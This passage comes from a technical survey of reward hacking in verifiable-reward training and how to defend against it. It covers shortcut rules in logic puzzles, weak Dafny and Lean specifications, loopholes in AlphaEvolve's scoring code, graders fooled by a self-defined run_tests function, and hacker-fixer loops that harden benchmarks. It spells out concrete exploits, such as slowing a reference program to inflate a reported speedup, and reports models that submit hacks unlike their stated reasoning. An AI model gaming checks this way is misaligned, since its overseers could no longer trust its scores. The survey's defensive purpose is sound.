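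Lean4lean reached its default step limit on five of the 175,187 modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of type definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche, which supports it, accepted the proof. A training harness should record step-limit failures and unsupported definitions separately from rejections. Neither should earn reward, but a designer who counts them as invalid proofs will overestimate how often the model cheats.

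Together, these checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis, as stated in Mathlib, follows from Lean's standard axioms. An error like the Collatz bug could not explain the result, because it would have had to get past several separately written checkers as well as two with proofs of consistency. No checker could settle whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had examined that one definition with great care, but a training set may contain thousands of formal statements, and a model can earn full reward by validly proving one that somebody wrote down wrongly, as the two faulty PutnamBench problems showed.

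## Cheating inside the permitted language

Even if a model can't reach the tests or fool the proof checker, it can still write a valid output that nobody wanted. The checks accept it because it meets every requirement in the specification, the written statement of what a correct output must do. The more ways of cheating a restriction removes, the more the reward depends on the specification.

### Labels in place of a rule

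Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels. A small puzzle of this kind might look like this:

| Train | Its car | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| train0 | Red, carries coal | East |
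| train1 | Blue, carries coal | West |
| train2 | Red, carries timber | East |
| train3 | Green, carries timber | West |

A good answer is that a train T is eastbound if it has a car C whose colour is red:

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

The model could also just list the eastbound trains:

`eastbound(train0). eastbound(train2).`

This is valid in the same language, because a bare fact is a rule with no conditions. A verifier that only checks whether the answer gives the right labels accepts both.

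To tell them apart, Helff and colleagues run the same answer on a copy of the puzzle that renames every train and car but keeps their properties. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because the copy contains no train0 or train2. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original and fails on the copy. The method needs only the model's answer, so it also works on models whose reasoning is hidden.

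They tested 16 models or settings on 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Hardest 250 puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts on the hardest 250 | Shortcuts on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
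| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 | 0 |

A verifier that checked only the labels would have credited GPT-5 nano with solving about 77% of the hardest puzzles instead of 3%. Across all models, more than 90% of shortcuts occurred in the harder half of the puzzles.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because no model trained without it took any. But they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models that had this training also took no shortcuts, which weakens the comparison. Olmo 3.1 is stronger evidence, since it had the same training as Olmo 3 but for longer, and it took 13 shortcuts.

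The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues, who trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps. The first copy was rewarded for correct labels on the original puzzle. Its scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, the original score kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart, on a scale where the maximum reward was 10. The second copy was rewarded on the renamed puzzles, and the gap stayed near zero. This was a single pair of runs with a small model, but only the verifier differed between them.

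GPT-5 sometimes disguised its list as a rule. On the small puzzle, the disguise would look like this, with the semicolon meaning "or":

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,car0); has_car(T,car2).`

A ban on bare facts would miss this answer. A grammar with no names for individual trains or cars would block both kinds of list, and the renaming check also catches both. But neither would stop a model from answering that a train is eastbound if it has a red car carrying coal or a red car carrying timber. That answer uses no names, but it still describes the eastbound trains one by one, so it would fail on a new eastbound train whose red car carries grain.

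### Specifications that ask for too little

Hard-coded answers to a few tests don't help a model that has to prove its program correct. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes down conditions that the result must meet, and an automatic solver tries to prove that the program always meets them. The weak point is then the list of conditions. Here is a sorting program whose author forgot one:

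```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line requires that no value in the result be larger than any later value. Like the evolved sorting program described earlier, this one ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no values to compare, so the condition holds and Dafny can prove the program correct. Adding the obvious missing conditions one at a time doesn't immediately fix the problem.

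| Conditions on the result | A wrong program that meets them |
|---|---|
| In order | Return an empty list |
| In order, and as long as the input | Return a list of zeros |
| In order, as long as the input, and containing only values from the input | Repeat the input's first value |
| In order, and containing each value exactly as often as the input does | None |

The last row needs one extra line, `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, where a multiset records how often each value occurs.

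Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, found similar gaps in a real training set. Tan trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs, and its average reward on held-out problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. Tan calls this "verified reward", but the score also gave partial credit to programs that compiled but failed verification.

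Tan then read the model's answers to five of the held-out problems. In one, about packing cowbells, the only condition on the answer was `result >= 0`, and the model's program returned 0. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function that computed the right answer, and the model's program called it. Neither program changed the specification or used `assume false`, a statement that lets Dafny prove anything, so Tan's checks for cheating did not catch them. Five problems are too few to show how much of the rise came from such answers.

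For the next runs, Tan started with a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks and had Claude Opus 4.5 score each one on difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the task, and how much of the solution it gave away. Filtering on these scores left 1,149 tasks, including 196 of the 677 from the same source as the first training set.

Tan reports an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1% on the filtered tasks, but these figures come from two different systems. The 9.7% is the final average reward of a seven-billion-parameter model that had one attempt per task. Its reward had peaked at 24.7% earlier in training. The 31.1% is the share of tasks that a 30-billion-parameter model solved within four attempts, with Dafny's error messages shown between attempts. That model had started at 5.4%. In the logged held-out attempts, 87 of the larger model's 90 successes came on the first try, so its size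 may matter more than the chance to correct its errors. Tan also warns against treating the comparison as a test of the extra attempts alone.

Filtering also left the model with less to learn from. If a model solves a task with probability p, a group of K attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ.

For groups of eight, this is 99% when the model solves the task half the time, but only 15% when it solves it 2% of the time. Tan suggests starting with tasks the model can already solve occasionally and moving to harder ones later.

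A specification can also describe the form of an answer without describing the task. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, a public set of prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as how often a word may appear. The reward depended only on the constraints. The model's median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and 18 after 390, while its reward reached the maximum. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times. The model answered "China" and received the full reward. A designer who rewarded a model only for obeying a grammar could expect a similar result, because the shortest valid text would score as well as any other.

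Goldstein and colleagues then trained the same model on document-writing tasks in which another language model judged whether the text covered the required content. The median answer stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, so length did not collapse, though the lengths aren't directly comparable because these tasks call for longer answers anyway. Late in training, 38% of answers under the form-only reward scored at least 0.8 out of 1 with fewer than 30 words, compared with none under the new reward.

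The judge was lenient. When Goldstein and colleagues compared it with human reviewers, it accepted 45 of the 78 answers that people had rejected, and rejected only 6 of the 227 that people had accepted. The model hadn't visibly exploited this after 390 training steps. But in the access-rule experiments, the proxies that scored too leniently did the most damage, so the model could still learn to cheat with longer training.

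### Theorems that don't match the problem

Formal mathematics has the same difficulty. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,300 problems in all, which produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings that Lean's conventions may have changed the meaning of a problem. For example, Lean defines 2 ÷ 0 as 0, and 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a careless translation can compile without an error but state a different problem.

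For 398 of the findings, the checks certified a fault, such as a theorem with a counterexample, assumptions that contradict each other, or an unsound axiom. Half of these, 199, were axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Several of the 13 versions also share most of their problems, so the totals can't be read as an error rate.

Contradictory assumptions are the easiest fault for a model to exploit for reward. An early version of one problem in the benchmark CombiBench assumed that a repeating sequence had no period shorter than N, but the formal definition of a period made that impossible. A model could therefore prove the theorem from the contradiction without doing any combinatorics, and comparator would accept the proof.

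To measure how faulty statements affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 statements with certified faults. The originals were impossible to prove, and the two provers tested had solved none of them. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Other faults raise scores. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested provers on a version of the ProofNet benchmark in which people had repaired statements that were too weak, pass rates fell.

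Unprovable statements and weak ones can partly cancel out in a benchmark score, but not in training. A model gets no reward from an unprovable statement and learns nothing from it, but it gets full reward for an easy proof of a weak one. A training set with equal numbers of both would therefore mostly teach the model to look for weak statements.

### Loopholes in scoring code

Some tasks have no right answer to compare with, only a quantity to maximize or minimize. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, is built for such tasks. A language model keeps rewriting a program, and the system builds on the versions that score best. This doesn't train the model, but it rewards loopholes in the scoring code much as training would. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found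 several such loopholes.

In one problem, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring code estimated its integrals numerically. Such an estimate uses the function's values at a limited number of points, so it can be far off if the function has narrow spikes between them. AlphaEvolve always ended up exploiting this error with a highly irregular function that received an impossibly high score.

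Georgiev and colleagues would allow only step functions with a maximum height and fixed-width steps if they tried the problem again. This restriction does close a gap in the check, because the integral of a step function is the sum of each step's height times its width. They hadn't yet tested this on the original problem, but the same format had worked well on closely related ones.

In a blog post, Terence Tao, one of the team, describes another loophole from *math discovery at scale* (Tao, 2025). AlphaEvolve had to find a polygon in which every corner is exactly the same distance from four others. The scoring code ignored tiny differences between distances, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place. Two tight clusters of four points would be enough, because the code would count each point as equally far from all four points in the other cluster. GPU programs that lower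 their precision exploit a similar tolerance.

Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which keeps a guaranteed lower and upper bound for every number. Neither solves the polygon problem completely. Requiring exact fractions would exclude some correct shapes, because even an equilateral triangle can't have fractions for all its coordinates. Interval arithmetic can prove that two corners are at least a certain distance apart, which would rule out the clusters, but it generally can't prove that two distances are equal.

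Georgiev and colleagues avoided this in another problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. They accepted arrangements with a total overlap below about 10⁻²⁰, which was safe because they could then prove that an arrangement with no overlap existed nearby.

Where exact answers aren't available, the score can be based on the worst case. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor. If the sofa's position were checked only at fixed moments, it could pass through a wall between checks. Tao and colleagues therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor the whole time. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best possible sofa.

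Exact checks can be slow, so some teams save them for the end. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search that uses rounded numbers. A separate program then converts the best solution to fractions and recalculates everything exactly, except for logarithms, which it rounds in the direction that can't make the result look better than it is. This protects the published result, but in reinforcement learning a check at the end would be too late, because the model would already have learned any trick that the rounded score rewarded.

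A narrow output format didn't prevent cheating in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) either. AlphaEvolve had to write a ranking function, whose value should fall at every step of a geometric procedure to help show that the procedure ends. The function could use only a fixed list of measurements, including the number of objects the procedure had created so far, which works as a clock. A function that subtracts this count from a large number falls whenever the count rises, whatever happens to the geometry. AlphaEvolve used such signals to cheat in the first few runs. The designer has to check what each permitted input reveals, as well as what the function can do with it.

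### What each remedy catches

Hidden cases catch most of the cheats on programs and rules. A train that differs from those in the puzzle exposes both the list of names and the rule about coal and timber. One list with a known sorted version exposes the empty sort, and one worked example of the cowbell problem exposes the program that returns 0. So even a program that Dafny has proved correct is worth running through a few tests. But tests can't catch the program that called the helper function, because its answers are right, and they don't help with a theorem, which has no inputs to try.

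Renaming or otherwise transforming a problem is easier, because nobody has to work out new answers. But it only tests whether the model's output is consistent. Shuffling a list shouldn't change its sorted version, and the empty sort passes that test because it returns an empty list both times. For the trains, the new names should also be random, because a model that could predict them could list the old and new names together and pass both checks.

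A stronger specification can close a gap permanently, as the extra line does for sorting. But many tasks have no short, complete specification, and a complete one can reveal the solution. In the farm problem, the designer could mark the helper function as `ghost`, which lets a Dafny specification use it but stops the program from calling it. The model could still copy the formula inside the function. The sorting conditions avoid this problem because they describe the required result without showing how to compute it.

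A person also has to review the specifications, and language models can help only with the first pass. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested models on 92 problems from benchmarks with known errors, asking about six kinds of fault in each problem. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a reviewer would have to dismiss about three false alarms for every real fault. The share of false alarms would probably be higher in an ordinary training set with fewer errors. The models were best at detecting wrong definitions and missing conditions, and worst at detecting subtle changes in meaning introduced by translation into Lean.

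Simple programs can find some weak specifications before anyone reads them. A designer can try returning zero, an empty list or the unchanged input on every Dafny task, and inspect any task where the verifier accepts the result. A strong prover can help find weak theorem statements in a similar way. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved Problem 124 from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal statement was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. If a supposedly hard problem turns out to have a very short proof, the designer should reread the statement before rewarding the model for the proof.

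## Measuring what the restriction costs

A restriction lowers the training score both when it blocks a cheat and when it blocks a correct solution, so the score alone can't show how many correct solutions were blocked. To measure that, a designer needs to run the restriction on two sets of outputs, one known to be legitimate and one known to be hacks, and report the share of each that it forbids. Without such labels, the 29% of proofs that LongCat's structural check removed could be mostly cheats or mostly legitimate proofs.

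Reference solutions are a convenient source of honest outputs, but a model may write quite differently from the people who wrote them, so the collection should also include the model's own solutions, confirmed as honest by a slower check or a person. It also needs to be large, because even if the restriction forbids none of n honest outputs, the actual rate of false rejections could be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). For example, 300 honest solutions with no rejections only show that the rate is probably below 1%.

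The designer should count both the outputs that the restriction forbids and the problems that lose all their known solutions, since those problems may no longer be solvable. A problem that loses four of its five known solutions can still be solved.

The two percentages leave out some of the cost, which has three parts:

| Cost | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| The output language can't express a solution | Try to rewrite each forbidden honest solution in the language |
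| A permitted solution is harder to find | Give the same model the same problems and number of attempts, with and without the restriction |
| Generating, checking or running the output takes longer | Record time and memory for the same outputs |

Hiding the tests, for example, forbids no correct program, but models still solved fewer of the original *ImpossibleBench* tasks when they couldn't see them.

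### When rejecting honest work still pays

In a made-up example, a designer trains two copies of a model on the same 1,000 problems, only one of them with a restriction, which forbids 10% of honest solutions and nearly all hacks. The designer then uses a trusted check to sort the final answers.

| | No restriction | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions written | 400 | 600 |
| Honest solutions forbidden | 0 | 60 |
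| Honest solutions accepted | 400 | 540 |
| Hacks accepted | 400 | 20 |
| Proxy score | 80% | 56% |
| True performance | 40% | 54% |

The restricted model writes honest solutions more often because training no longer rewards most hacks. Its true performance is 14 points higher, even though its proxy score is 24 points lower.

More generally, let H₀ be the number of honest solutions the model writes after unrestricted training, H₁ the number after restricted training, and f the share of those that the restriction forbids. The restriction raises true performance if

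(1 − f) · H₁ > H₀.

In the example, if the restriction forbade a third of honest solutions, the model would solve as many problems honestly as it would without the restriction. But if the unrestricted model had never learned to hack and had also solved 600 problems, the restriction would have lost 60 solutions without preventing any hacking. The designer therefore needs at least a small unrestricted run for comparison.

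### The price of banning native evaluation

A harness that permits only Lean's three standard axioms rejects every proof that uses native evaluation, including honest ones.

Checking proofs without native evaluation can be very slow. *Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4* (2026) measured the same files with and without it. One file includes a proof that 486 forecasts of eight football matches, each a win, draw or loss, are enough to guarantee that at least one forecast has at most one error. Lean has to check this for all 6,561 possible sets of results.

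| File | Proof kernel only | With native evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Small upper bounds | 99.5 minutes, 58.7 GiB | 24.0 seconds, 3.76 GiB |
| Small lower bounds | 103.1 seconds, 7.46 GiB | 57.1 seconds, 3.63 GiB |
| Football forecasts | 77.1 minutes, 357.0 GiB | 37.7 seconds, 3.75 GiB |

Native evaluation was about 250 times faster on the first file but less than twice as fast on the second. Memory may be the bigger problem for a harness that checks many proofs at once. Checking the main file of *A Lean-Certified Proof of K_8(4, 2) = 23* (2026) without native evaluation also took 143 GiB of memory. If the harness sets a time or memory limit, it will wrongly reject valid proofs that exceed it.

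A better proof can avoid much of this slowdown. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) proves the same theorem with and without native evaluation. The theorem is that multiplying two three-by-three matrices takes at least 23 multiplications in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. Compiled checks ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than checks in the proof kernel, but the version with native evaluation took about 478,000 hours of processor time, compared with about 530,000 without it.

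The totals are close because the second version did less work. One search in the first version had about 740 billion steps, too many for the proof kernel. Tomar replaced it with a short lemma and two searches that together were a tenth of the size. A model in training may not find a shortcut like that.

Sometimes dividing up the computation is enough to work within the restriction. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) forbids native evaluation throughout and splits its computation into 3,204 pieces, each with its own certificate.

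Ramos and Soria (2026), in *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, proved 2,627 theorems about the Pokémon Trading Card Game, covering its rules and the pooled results of many tournaments. They used native evaluation directly in only 145 of them (5.5%), but these include the main results, about which mixtures of decks leave no player with a reason to switch. When they tried Lean's ordinary `decide` tactic instead, it got stuck or ran out of time, because the proof kernel is slow at evaluating the kind of loop they had used. They concluded that they could rewrite the loops, but that this would take a lot of work and make the proofs far slower to check. A ban on native evaluation would have made these theorems harder to prove, but still possible.

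The same seems to be true of some AI-written proofs. *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025) describes running SafeVerify on Kimina-Prover's published miniF2F solutions. Eleven used native evaluation, and all the others passed. According to OpenAI's o3, one of the eleven used it only to count the elements of a small set.

GasStationManager later built an AI agent that replaces native evaluation with ordinary proofs. *Automated verification of native_decide* (GasStationManager, 2025) reports that the agent eventually succeeded on every proof tried, including the prover Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a few of Kimina-Prover's proofs. Some replacements took longer than others, and a model in training would have to find them within its usual number of attempts.

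### Whether to allow it

Lean's users disagree about native evaluation. In the discussion that GasStationManager started, Henrik Böving, comparator's developer, said that native evaluation is mainly useful for its speed. He considers it perfectly fine when the user writes the procedure and no third party can insert code into it. Another participant, Mirek Olšák, argued that Lean should eventually trust native evaluation, because the proof kernel will never be as fast as compiled code. He suggested having Lean record which unverified functions each use relies on.

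Critics point out how much extra code a user has to trust. In *Trusting native_decide* (Voss, 2025), Mario Carneiro calls the current compiler "unsound by design", partly because programmers can attach fast replacement code that doesn't match a function's definition. Ramos and Soria wrote that they knew of no reported compiler bugs of the kind that would invalidate their proofs. But Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention known bugs in native code generation that have led to proofs of `False`, and Trail of Bits later found a compiled text function that did the same.

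Tomar also found that Lean looks up compiled code by name without checking that it was built from the current definition. In a toy example, Tomar got Lean to accept a proof of `False` by leaving an outdated library in place. The real proof guards against this by recording a fingerprint of each compiled library.

Böving's condition is a strong argument for a ban in training, because the model is a third party that writes code. A designer could still get the speed of compiled code by writing the checker and letting the model supply only the data. Tomar's compiled checkers work this way, and each comes with a proof that it accepts only valid data. Jason Rute suggested using native evaluation as a first approximation and replacing it later. In training, a model could use native evaluation to test ideas but earn reward only for an ordinary proof.

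A recent change to Lean makes it easier to measure how many honest proofs a ban on native computation rejects. Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* that each native computation would appear in the axiom listing under its own name. A harness can recheck rejected proofs with these axioms allowed and count how many then pass. Those proofs failed only because of the ban, and the designer can examine a sample to estimate how many are honest.

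The change could also break an existing harness. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean 4.29.0 introduced the new axioms and 4.35.0 removed the old `Lean.trustCompiler`. A harness that checks only for the old name would now let native evaluation through, while one with a list of permitted axioms would still reject it.

### Does a required format weaken reasoning?

Researchers have also disagreed about how much forcing a model's answer into a fixed format hurts its performance. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that format restrictions could make models worse at reasoning, especially a mode that forces the output into JSON, a notation for structured data, but the same restrictions improved accuracy on classification tasks. Models generally reasoned better with looser formats, and answers that a program couldn't parse were not the main cause of the differences.

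*CRANE* (2025) attributes weaker reasoning under constrained decoding to grammars that allow only the final answer. A model does a limited amount of computation per token, so if it has to answer immediately, it can't work through intermediate steps. *CRANE* shows that adding suitable rules to the grammar can always preserve the model's reasoning ability. Its method lets the model reason freely and constrains only the parts that need a strict format. It beat both ordinary constrained decoding and unconstrained generation by up to 10 percentage points on two sets of reasoning problems, GSM-symbolic and FOLIO.

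*The Format Tax* (2026) found that every open-weight model tested got worse at reasoning and writing when it had to produce structured output, while recent closed models resisted the effect. Most of the loss came from the prompt that asked for the format, and enforcing the format with a grammar added little more.

These results are easier to reconcile once we separate the request for a format from its enforcement. A designer can do this with four versions of the same test:

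| Version | Prompt | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| A | Doesn't mention a format | None |
| B | Asks for the format | None |
| C | Asks for the format | On the whole output |
| D | Asks for the format after free reasoning | On the answer only |

The drop in accuracy from version A to version B is the effect of asking the model to restrict its output. The drop from B to C is the effect of the mask, including the way it distorts the model's choices. Comparing only A with C combines the two drops and so overstates the effect of the mask. Version D shows how much accuracy free reasoning recovers.

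The effect of a restriction also depends on the task. A required format can help with classification, because classification needs few intermediate steps and a fixed list of labels rules out irrelevant answers. The grammar's coverage can also change the result, as Biagiola and colleagues found when incomplete filters blocked ordinary TypeScript programs.

If the prompt causes most of the loss, switching from masking to rejection won't help much, because the designer still has to tell the model which language to use. *The Format Tax* recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model answer freely and then reformat the answer, or think at length before answering. Rewording the prompt wasn't enough. It is unclear whether training would close the gap for open-weight models, though GrammarRL's gains on other tasks suggest models can adapt to a grammar.

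### Speed in a restricted GPU language

The small language μCUTLASS made GPT-5-mini's GPU programs about 3.2 times as fast on average and GPT-5.2's 1.4 times as fast. The weaker model gained more, probably because the language let it leave out details that the stronger model could already handle.

These results don't show how much the DSL itself limits speed, because the models could fall back on ordinary CUDA. To measure that, a designer would also need the fastest programs that experts can write in each language. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert's program takes 50 microseconds in CUDA and 60 in the DSL, while the model's takes 120 in CUDA and 80 in the DSL. The DSL currently cuts the running time of the model's program by a third. But if the model learned to match the expert in both languages, its program would take 20% longer in the DSL than in CUDA, so a restriction that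 helps early in training could hold the model back later.

If no expert program exists, the designer can use the hardware limit from *SOL-ExecBench* as a reference. The designer should also report the share of problems solved, because a restriction that makes the model fail on the hardest problems could raise the average speed by removing them from the average.

### Penalising change instead of restricting outputs

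Another way to discourage hacking is to penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared such penalties while training Qwen3-4B on programming problems. The training grader could be fooled because it gave full reward to any answer that defined its own `run_tests` function, if that function ran without an error.

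The standard penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their original values. Zhao and colleagues also tried a variant that penalizes only answers written without the training run's system prompt, the instructions that come before each problem. The table gives results with that prompt included and accuracy measured by trusted tests.

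| Training | Accuracy | Wrong answers that fooled the grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| GRPO with the standard penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| GRPO with the variant | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The standard penalty stopped the hacking, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model under all four prompts tested. The penalty discourages every change from the original model, including changes that improve its programming. The variant kept most of the improvement in accuracy. But accuracy under the training prompt had a standard deviation of 6.3 points for GRPO without a penalty and 3.8 for the variant, so the differences between methods are uncertain.

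A restriction could have closed this exploit while ruling out almost no honest solutions. If the harness ran only its own tests, the model's `run_tests` function would not affect the reward. But the designer would have to anticipate the exploit, whereas neither penalty requires knowing what the exploit is.

Accuracy alone understates the value of preventing this hack. Training without a penalty still raised accuracy by 7.4 points. By the earlier formula, a restriction that forbade 10% of honest solutions would therefore raise accuracy further only if the model wrote honest solutions to more than 50.4% of the problems. But about half of the answers that passed the exploitable grader were wrong, and someone relying on that grader couldn't have told which.

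## Testing the restriction before and during training

Before training, a designer can look for gaps in a restriction by telling a capable model to cheat. Training will then test the restriction far more thoroughly, so the designer also needs a way to notice when the policy finds a gap that the earlier attempts missed.

### Attacking the checks first

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told three leading models to pass the checks on 1,968 command-line tasks without doing the tasks. The models couldn't see the checking code, but they found a way to cheat on 323 tasks, or 16%. Many of these tasks had several weaknesses. One required a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and models passed its check by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process, or replacing the program that reports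 the resolutions.

Repairing one weakness leaves the others open, so Zhong and colleagues built a loop of three AI agents that repeats up to ten times per task:

1. A hacker gets up to three attempts to pass the check without solving the task. If all three fail, the loop ends.
2. A fixer studies the successful cheat and changes the check to reject it.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. The loop keeps the change only if the solver passes.

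The hacker can read the checking code, and fixers working on different tasks share their repairs. On one KernelBench task, the reported speedup was a ratio, so a hacker inflated it to almost 94,000 times by slowing down the reference program. None of 49 attempts without access to the code found this trick. Running the reference program and the submitted program in separate processes prevents it.

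Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as both the hacker and the fixer. They then tested the repaired checks against a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and sometimes gave it a description of a publicly known exploit. The table shows the share of attempts that passed.

| Benchmark and type of attempt | Original checks | Repaired checks |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, attacks without hints | 76% | 0% |
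| KernelBench, honest attempts | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, honest attempts | 76% | 65% |

The 98% for honest KernelBench attempts came only after an extra repair. The loop's final check had at first rejected every honest attempt, because the solver was a fixed reference program instead of a model. It didn't use PyTorch's standard function for loading custom GPU code, so the fixer could block that function without making the solver fail. Zhong and colleagues had to show the fixer the rejected honest programs and ask it to relax the check. A designer who narrows an output language in response to attacks could make the same mistake, so they should measure false rejections again after every change.

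The 0% result also doesn't rule out smaller fake speedups, because an attack in the KernelBench tests counted as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12 times. A fake speedup of two times wouldn't count, although it would earn plenty of reward in training.

Terminal Bench was harder to repair. With three attempts per task and no hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro still beat the repaired checks on 30% of tasks, down from 56%. A policy in training gets many more than three attempts. Some tasks can't be checked in their current form. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. The designer has to change the environment or drop the task.

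To test an output restriction this way, the hacker should work under the same mask, sandbox or axiom list as the policy. The hacker should also be at least as capable as the policy is likely to become, because the loop fixes only the flaws the hacker finds.

### How quickly a rare cheat can take over

A hack that rarely appears before training can still become dominant. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks. Models that hacked more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach onset. The order of the problems and the learning rate also affected when onset occurred, and more attempts per problem made it occur earlier.

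Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that tracks how likely the model is to solve, hack or fail each problem. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they used it to predict the median onset of hacking for eight training plans with a 4-billion-parameter model. The predictions were off by 11.3%, while estimates from five real runs of each plan were off by 23.5%. They also used the simulator to find an order of problems that let the model train for 96.6% longer before onset. The simulator is useful when a designer knows about a loophole but can't close it yet. It can't predict hacking through a loophole that nobody has found, because it learns from runs in which a detector has already labelled the hacks.

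### Signs of a breach

Three measurements can reveal that a policy has got around a restriction, though each can also change for innocent reasons.

| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The pass rate suddenly rises | The model has just learned to write in the output language |
| Fewer of the outputs that pass the fast check also pass a stricter one | The stricter check rejects some honest work |
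| The model passes a task that has no honest solution | The task turns out to be solvable after all |

LongCat's team discovered its nine cheats after the first of these. But a cheat can spread slowly, or replace honest solutions without changing the pass rate, which is another reason to recheck a sample of passing outputs more strictly. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme gap between reward and correctness. A model that answered questions about charts earned reward only for the format of its answers, and its reward rose by a factor of 4.7 while its accuracy rose by a factor of only 1.1.

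For the third sign, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) used programming tasks from *ImpossibleBench*, whose tests contradict the instructions. Training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments with loopholes raised its pass rate on one set of these impossible tasks from 3% to 38%. Some copies had also been taught a set of written principles, including one against gaming evaluations. Those copies learned to hack too, and monitors caught a smaller share of their hacks.

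Reading the model's reasoning is a less dependable test. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes some training runs in which the model worked on an honest algorithm in its reasoning and then submitted a hack.

### Alarms made from impossible tasks

A designer can mix impossible tasks into the training set as alarms. For theorem proving, GasStationManager suggested adding statements known to be false. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the checker is faulty. Another version adds both a statement and its negation and raises the alarm if the model "proves" both, so the designer doesn't need to know which is true.

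Jason Rute pointed out that a model might not try to prove something blatantly false. In the DeepSeek proof that GasStationManager examined, `apply?` appeared in a failed attempt to prove a true intermediate step. A model that exploits a bug like this only when stuck on a plausible claim might never do so on an absurd one.

A better alarm is therefore a normal training problem with a small change that makes it false. For example, x + 1/x is at least 2 for every positive number x. Changing "at least 2" to "greater than 2" makes the theorem false, but only when x is 1. The designer should prove in Lean that the changed theorem is false, to rule out a translation mistake that makes it provable. Any accepted proof of the changed theorem would then contradict the designer's proof, so something in the checking must have gone wrong.

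If each training step included five alarms and the model attempted each one 32 times, as in DeepSeek's training, it would make 160 attempts per step. A cheat that appeared independently in 1% of those attempts would set off at least one alarm in about 80% of steps.

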